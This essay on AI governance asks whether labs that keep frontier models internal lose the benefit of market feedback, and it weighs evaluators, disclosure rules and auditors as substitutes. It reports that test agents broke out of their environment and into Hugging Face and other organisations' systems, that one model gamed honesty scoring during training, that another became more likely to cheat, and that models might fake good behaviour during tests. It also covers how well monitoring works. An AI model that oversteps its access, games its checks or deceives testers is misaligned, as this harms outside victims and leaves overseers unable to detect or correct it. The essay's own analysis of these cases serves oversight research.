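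Apollo's prediction that labs would sell less looks wrong so far. The strongest models mostly reached the public in some form within months, and Anthropic put a new top model on sale in June, September and November. Selling has also been very profitable compared with the forecasts. *AI 2027* gave its leading lab $35 billion in revenue for 2026, and Anthropic alone had made about $33 billion by the end of September. Anthropic's finances roughly suggest that customers use a third to a half of its compute, which is more than the 28% in the *Compute Forecast*. Labs have also been less secretive than Apollo expected, since Anthropic publicly disclosed Model 2.

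The predictions of government intervention made in seven interviews also look wrong about its direction, at least for now. One frontier-lab researcher thought the FBI would raid a lab that kept such a model to itself. In 2026 the US government instead took Fable 5 off the market and delayed GPT-5.6. Others had predicted officials would demand access for themselves, which is closer to what happened.

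The year's releases are consistent with *AI 2027*, in which the fictional company OpenBrain also sells its best models in 2026. OpenBrain stops selling them when AI triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. In August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The interview predictions are harder to judge. Field and colleagues asked about AI that could "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models, and Fable 5 arguably meets that definition. If it does, the four interviewees who expected public release were right about Anthropic. The predictions of interviewees who had in mind an AI that could replace researchers haven't been tested yet.

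The test may come fairly soon. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that by early 2026, progress on measurable predictions was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. Agent-2 appears 21 months after the scenario's publication, which at that pace becomes 32 months, or about the end of 2027. If that pace holds, the paper puts the rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, and later still once it allows for slower growth in compute and staff. But it graded only the predictions for 2025, and progress may have been faster in 2026.

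One forecaster told Field and colleagues that extensive internal-only use of very advanced systems would signal that progress was about to speed up sharply. Model 2 is a weak sign, since it was only slightly better overall than what Anthropic sold. The far more powerful unreleased models that employees described to Axios in November would be a stronger one. How long those models stay internal will be better evidence about the forecasts than the 2026 releases were.

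### The argument against delaying only the release

By late June 2026, Anthropic had had Mythos Preview internally for four months, Fable 5 was off the market, and OpenAI was limiting access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The AI Futures Project, which produced the OpenBrain story, then published *Beware delaying public deployment*. The post tentatively argues that nobody should delay a model's release without also slowing its development and internal use.

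It starts from a simple picture of how an AI might seize power. A lab uses one AI internally to build a better one, which it then releases. If the new AI is able and inclined to take over, it does. Otherwise, the lab uses it to build the next. Since the disaster follows a release, the obvious precaution is to test each model before selling it. But by then the AI that did the research has already shaped its successor's goals. If the first AI had goals nobody intended, or served only a handful of people, the second probably will too.

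According to the post, probably no one could stop the release at that stage. A model capable of taking over might fake good behaviour during tests or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back. Competition would push the lab to release something so useful. Even if the lab refused, the model might escape, or thieves might steal and release it.

Delaying release also has drawbacks. While a lab withholds a model, the public and most politicians have an outdated idea of what AI can do, and power concentrates in the few organisations that have the best AI. Outside researchers can't study the model or use it for safety work. According to the post, a limited release to selected partners loses most of the benefits of a public release.

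A footnote goes further, proposing that labs publicly release models that can automate all or nearly all of AI research before using them for internal research. Customers would then be the first to find a model's faults, in settings where mistakes matter less than when the model is building its successor. The footnote acknowledges that internal use might help a lab judge whether a model's goals are sound.

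The main objection to public release is that a model can help people make biological weapons or attack computer systems. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay reduces this danger in the short term. It considers the effect over one to five years unclear, because early release also shows society what the risks are and gives more defenders access. It also considers a policy of always keeping public models well behind the strongest ones, so that defenders have a permanent advantage. That would cost labs a great deal of money, and people would be badly prepared if public models suddenly became much more capable.

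Helping rivals is "plausibly the biggest downside" of releasing a model, according to the post. Other developers could use the model in their own research or distil it, which would bring dangerous AI closer and shrink the leader's lead. The author guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this and suggests that labs could block requests about frontier AI research, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable 5. But then outsiders couldn't test the models' ability to do that research, which is what makes them dangerous inside a lab.

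The author also worries about laws that add duties when a model is released, such as liability for serious harm. A lab might respond by withholding a model from customers while its staff kept using it, because internal use rarely harms outsiders directly. The author is far from confident that such laws do more harm than good, and grants that delaying a release may be a useful first step towards slowing internal work.

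The central point seems right to me as a matter of logic only if the danger really does arise during research.

OpenAI came close to following the advice in August, when it restricted its own work on Astra and delayed the launch. Anthropic had done much less to limit its staff's use of Mythos Preview.

The proposal to release first is harder to carry out. Mythos Preview illustrates the difficulty, although it could not automate research by itself. The model could break into major operating systems, and its safeguards were not ready in February 2026. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to either sell it then without them or keep its own researchers from using it until June. The post favours early release on the grounds that the risk of a global catastrophe from a model at that level is quite low. That may be correct, but a wave of break-ins could do great damage and still fall far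 short of a global catastrophe.

A lab that adopted the rule alone would also give up its head start, since its rivals could start using the model for research on the same day as its own staff. Few labs would do that voluntarily, so the rule would probably have to apply to all of them at once.

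## If the strongest models stay inside, does market feedback disappear?

If a lab released each model before using it for research, outside users would report many of its faults. Labs usually use a model for research first, and if they stopped selling their strongest models, customers couldn't report those models' faults at all. The argument that the market makes AI companies careful assumes that customers use the strongest model, so it seems to fail once a lab keeps that model for itself.

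Market feedback doesn't disappear completely, because it has two separate functions. It reveals unexpected behaviour, since customers use a model in ways its developers never tried. It also enforces good conduct, since a lab whose model misbehaves may lose sales, face lawsuits or damage its reputation. A lab that loses nothing by ignoring faults has little commercial reason to fix them, even if it hears about every one. But no lab can fix a fault until someone finds it, however much money it stands to lose.

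### What survives each kind of withholding

When a lab delays a release, customers still find the model's faults, but later. The risk of losing those customers gives the lab a reason to fix faults from the start, because it knows they will eventually judge the model. But neither the feedback nor the risk helps with damage the model does before launch. If Mythos Preview had been slipping errors into the code it wrote for Anthropic's staff, the errors would have reached other systems before any customer could complain.

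Partners in a limited release may be better observers than the public, since many are experts and can talk to the lab directly. But Mythos Preview's partners were limited to cybersecurity, so they learned little about how it behaved in other work, such as a long research project. Partners can also punish a lab by leaving, though a partner with free credits and early access to a scarce tool has less reason to complain.

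Releasing a safeguarded sibling such as Fable 5, which shares its weights with Mythos 5, preserves most of the market feedback. Customers use it for a huge amount of ordinary work, and a fault they find probably exists in Mythos 5 too. The lab loses sales if it doesn't fix the fault. But customers can't find faults in subjects that the safeguards block, or bad behaviour that the safeguards suppress.

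Customers don't use a model like Anthropic's Model 2, so only the lab's staff and any outside testers can find its faults. The lab loses sales because of those faults only if the model damages something customers buy or causes harm that becomes public.

### How long can a rare fault stay hidden?

Suppose a model deletes a file and then denies having done so once in every 10 million interactions. The lab's 5,000 staff each interact with the model 200 times a day, or a million times in total, so they encounter this fault about once every ten days. If the lab releases the model and the public interacts with it a billion times a day, the fault appears 100 times a day.

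The public encounters the fault a thousand times as often as staff do, but staff will probably still encounter it within weeks. If each interaction carries the same independent risk, the chance that staff go *n* days without encountering it is about e^(−0.1*n*). That chance is 1.5% over the 42 days that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before its partners did. If the fault were a hundred times rarer, staff would have only a 4% chance of encountering it in those 42 days, while the public would encounter it about once a day.

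Labs also run agents that work without a person watching each step. If agents add 100 million interactions a day, the fault would appear about ten times a day inside the lab, and public users would encounter it only ten times as often. Very large-scale internal use is realistic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other internal work.

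However, the public uses a model in more varied ways than a lab's staff do. Suppose a fault appears once in every thousand conversations in which a distressed person asks for medical advice. Such conversations might make up one in 10,000 of the public's interactions but only one in a million of the staff's. The public would encounter the fault 100 times a day, staff would encounter it once in 1,000 days, and agents that only write code never would. Customers can't reveal every fault, though, such as one that appears only when an agent works for days on a lab's own research systems.

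Someone also has to notice the fault. Most people who get a strange answer probably just close the window, but an engineer who knows the model well may realise something is wrong.

| Who uses the model | How often the fault appears | Share that leads to a useful report | Average time between reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 100 times a day | 1 in 1,000 | 10 days |
| Staff | Once in 10 days | 1 in 2 | 20 days |
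| Staff, if the fault is outside their usual work | Once in 1,000 days | 1 in 2 | 2,000 days |
| Internal agents, with good monitoring | 10 times a day | 1 in 10 | 1 day |
| Internal agents, without monitoring | 10 times a day | None | No reports |

These numbers are invented, but they show why heavy use alone doesn't determine whether a lab finds a fault. Depending on how well it monitors its agents, a lab could find this one sooner than its customers would or miss it for years.

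In February 2026, before anyone outside Anthropic had used Mythos Preview, staff saw the model writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" during training and padding its answers with disclaimers to score better on honesty. They threw away three days of training and changed the tasks that had taught it to do this, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The company did much worse with the outside contractors who give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors had around 133 million exchanges with models whose filters were off. A fault that appears once in 10 million exchanges would have turned up about 13 times. But the setting that turned off the filters also stopped suspicious conversations from being recorded as such, so nobody could find those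 conversations without going back to the raw transcripts.

### What GPT-4o's users noticed

In April 2025, users exposed a fault in OpenAI's GPT-4o that the company's tests had missed. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update that caused the model to flatter them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also reinforced people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

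OpenAI's automated tests of the update had looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured flattery. A small group of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' approval.

Users helped cause the fault as well as expose it. OpenAI had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this change, combined with others, weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check, because people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

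Afterwards OpenAI added tests for flattery to its launch process. It promised to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when user ratings look good, and to take testers' impressions more seriously. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. As OpenAI described them, these checks apply to launches, so a model it never launches might never face them.

The episode gives some support to the objection that labs lose little by withholding models, because customers reward pleasing or useful output more than trustworthy conduct. Users in the trial preferred a flattering model, and a company that buys a coding agent may likewise care more about how much work it finishes than whether it breaks rules.

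But customers give labs more than ratings. Once hundreds of millions of people had the update, OpenAI learned within days from their use of it what its small trial had missed. Customers also have good reason to punish dishonesty that costs them money. An accountant who finds invented figures in a client's tax return may well cancel the subscription. The objection is strongest for faults that customers enjoy, can't see, or don't suffer from themselves. The market offered poor protection against those faults even when labs sold all their models.

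### An unreleased model breaks into Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 showed that a model with no customers can still harm someone outside the lab. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on several models when their agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026).

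| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents breaking the rules of their test environments |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
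| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

The June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and most of the other dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). About a week after the main intrusion, OpenAI found out what its agents had done. By then Hugging Face had detected the activity, stopped it and told the public.

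So outsiders can reveal the faults of a model that isn't for sale. But even Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, couldn't tell which model was behind the attack after reconstructing more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI could have detected the problem without customers. It had monitors that read models' written reasoning, and it ran them on most of its staff's coding agents but not on these tests. It later ran its current monitors on the records and concluded that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. But the staff who looked into the June alert had let the test continue, so better detection would have helped only if people had acted on it. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a test.

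### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, starting on 23 July. It found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incident dated from April. By 30 July Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

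The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Such runs were hundreds of times more common than the fault in the example, but Anthropic missed them because it generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts afterward. If a lab reads one transcript in a hundred, it has about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

Even the July review missed another set of tests that had been connected to the internet by mistake, and with them an intrusion in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found both in August, about seven months after the intrusion, while gathering transcripts for METR. The company searched the 481 million transcripts only after that, and found no other case as serious.

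Selling these models would probably not have exposed the problem. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was on general sale that spring, but with safeguards that Anthropic says would have blocked this behaviour. The company had removed those safeguards for the tests to measure what the model could do.

The two labs' incidents suggest that labs can't rely on victims to report intrusions. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not notice theirs. Anthropic learned of its intrusions because a competitor had disclosed a similar incident.

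### Why harm to outsiders can still cost a lab

If a lab's AI agent damages someone's systems, that person can sue the lab even if they have never bought anything from it. Customers of the lab's other models may also hear about the incident and wonder how well the lab protects their data.

Politicians can also put pressure on labs. After Anthropic's disclosure, members of Congress sent it questions. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they called its refusal to provide some of the information "deeply concerning." They complained that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months, and asked the company to commit to a full report including METR's findings. In September, representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face met a House committee looking into loss of control over AI.

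The labs also lost research time because of the incidents. OpenAI locked away the prototype and delayed training runs. Anthropic suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks and stopped outside cybersecurity testing of unreleased models until it had new precautions. The labs took these steps voluntarily, though presumably partly because of what regulators, courts and the press might do if it happened again.

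Evidence of lost sales is harder to find. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July, and its third-quarter revenue still exceeded that of the whole first half of the year. Revenue might have grown even faster without the incidents, but customers clearly didn't leave in large numbers.

A lab bears most of these costs only if someone traces the harm to it. Suppose a break-in would cost a lab $100 million if everyone knew who was responsible. If victims notice half of all break-ins and can trace a fifth of those, the lab's expected loss is $10 million per break-in. A lab that cared only about money would spend no more than that to prevent one. Both OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves, so they bore costs that a less candid lab might have avoided.

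### Does feedback on public models improve private ones?

A lab can answer that it trains its private and public models in similar ways, so customers' complaints about a released model also help it improve the ones it keeps private. This argument has some merit. OpenAI, for example, can run its new flattery tests on any of its models, released or not. Anthropic relies on a similar inference in its August 2026 Risk Report, which cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the models it assessed, including Model 2.

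The intrusions by Anthropic's models also mildly support the idea that private models needn't behave worse than public ones. Of the three models in the July disclosure, only an internal research model stopped by itself after identifying its target as real. Opus 4.7, which customers could buy, also identified its target as real but carried on. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three isolated cases.

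The inference fails when a product behaves well because of what surrounds the model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack systems during the same test could drop more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy, was also involved in the incident, with its safeguards reduced. Satisfied Sol customers knew how the whole product behaved, which turned out to be a poor guide to the same model's behavior in a laboratory test.

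It also fails when a lab trains its private models differently. OpenAI's prototype came from experiments with models that the company didn't plan to sell. During training, it became more likely to cheat and to break rules on communication. Complaints about ChatGPT could hardly have corrected behavior that the prototype learned in a separate training run.

Finally, customer feedback becomes less useful as the gap between a lab's public and private models grows. Anthropic can probably learn a good deal about Model 2 from customers' experience with Fable 5, because the two are close in ability. A lab whose private model is two generations ahead has no similar model on sale. Anthropic lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" as one limitation of its risk assessment.

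Outside reviewers have already depended on evidence from public use. In its May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the company's evidence. Reviewers won't have evidence from public use when they judge a model that a lab never releases.

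### What could replace customers?

Several arrangements now try to give outsiders a view of models they can't buy.

| Arrangement | What it lets outsiders see | What it can cost the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Published risk reports | What the lab knows and decides to publish | Embarrassment, and material for critics and regulators |
| METR's October 2026 review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Public criticism, unless Anthropic vetoed it |
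| METR's staff inside Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as Anthropic's own risk teams see them | Public criticism, with redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Public criticism, with redactions and possible delays |
| Proposed disclosures on internal use | How a lab uses, tests and controls its internal models | Depends on whether regulators can act on them |
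| Auditors under the White House accord | Not yet clear | No known penalty |

Risk reports have been surprisingly revealing. Mowshowitz describes several lapses that Anthropic admitted in its August report. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring. In another, Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Few customers could have discovered either lapse by using Claude. Maheshwari and colleagues want labs to write such a report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and to argue in it that the model is safe enough to use.

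But a lab chooses what its public report contains. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its August report than in the public one that AI had not yet doubled its research speed. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, which read that version, calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it gave readers little indication of how close the company was to its own threshold.

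#### METR's reviews

METR's October 2026 review shows what a careful outsider can learn from documents alone. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because the company's training or safeguards were good enough.

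They also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but because it can veto the review, this check works only as long as the company allows it.

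On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, because the company couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Six METR staff now have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

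METR published its first results under this kind of access on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR disagreed with Anthropic on this second point, which no customer could have investigated.

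But readers couldn't check the reasoning themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is competent and independent.

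Some critics doubt that METR is independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges argues that such ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is weak on that last point, because examiners' authority comes from the law.

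Still, METR doesn't appear to be a captive reviewer. It has publicly criticised Anthropic several times. Charnock and colleagues mention that METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic discovered its January intrusion while collecting files for METR. These examples are better evidence that METR is a valuable source of information than that it can make a lab do anything.

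#### OpenAI's assessors and the problem of timing

In mid-November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a publication delay. With four assessors, a problem is less likely to go unnoticed because one friendly reviewer missed it, but a narrow scope could still keep them from seeing the riskiest internal work.

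Access during development matters because testing a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the dates support it, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype, so there would have been no pre-release test.

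METR's pilot review earlier in the year also covered more than finished products. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. But a four-week review can miss what a lab builds afterward.

After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the public still didn't get the full story. Investigators also can't be called in after an accident unless someone has noticed it.

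#### Disclosure rules and auditors

Charnock and colleagues proposed in April 2026 that labs should answer a standard set of questions about the models they use for sensitive internal work. The questions cover four subjects:

- **Capabilities:** how a model is related to those on sale, how it scores on a few public tests of AI research skill, and what share of internal computing it uses.
- **Usage:** what tasks it does, how long it works without human direction, and how many of its changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
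- **Safety measures:** how the lab monitors it, and whether the lab has tried to make it fool the monitors.
- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the lab forbids, and what it does when the model behaves badly.

Answers to these questions would have been useful in 2026. For instance, a regulator that asked labs how much of their testing they monitored might have discovered the gap at both OpenAI and Anthropic before the intrusions. To protect trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted third parties. They admit that a lab may not want to reveal how little human supervision its models get, because that could attract unwelcome scrutiny. But customers would have applied the same kind of scrutiny if the lab had released the models. Existing laws on internal use require some confidential reporting, but they don't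 specifically require answers to most of these questions.

Companies have also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House accord of September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire them by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores a bad audit apparently faces only some embarrassment.

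Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. Auditors need clear claims to check and accepted ways to check them, and Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has neither for the risk of losing control of AI. She also argues that good scores on alignment tests are hard to interpret, because they could mean that a model is safe or that training taught it to pass. She wants companies to publish the evidence so that many researchers can argue about what it means. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a related complaint at a technology conference in October, saying that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

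Cotra's objection applies less to simple facts. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of alignment to check the things that went wrong in the summer of 2026: whether a lab's monitors were running during a test, whether anyone answered an alert, and how many agents had access to the systems that store a model's weights.

#### Who can make a lab pay?

All these arrangements are better at revealing faults than at making labs fix them. An evaluator may know far more about Model 2 than any customer knows about Fable 5, but a customer can act alone by cancelling a subscription. METR can publish a critical report, but it needs someone with more power to act on it.

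Governments have that power, and they could use evaluators' findings to fine a lab or stop it from using a model internally. Customers could use the findings too. A bank that buys Fable 5.2 can't test Anthropic's private models, but it could refuse to renew its contract unless outside evaluators reported that the company was monitoring those models properly. Insurers and shareholders could set similar conditions. This would put some market pressure on models that are never sold, if labs let evaluators publish enough for buyers to tell good conduct from bad. Anthropic's few largest customers would be in the best position to insist on it.
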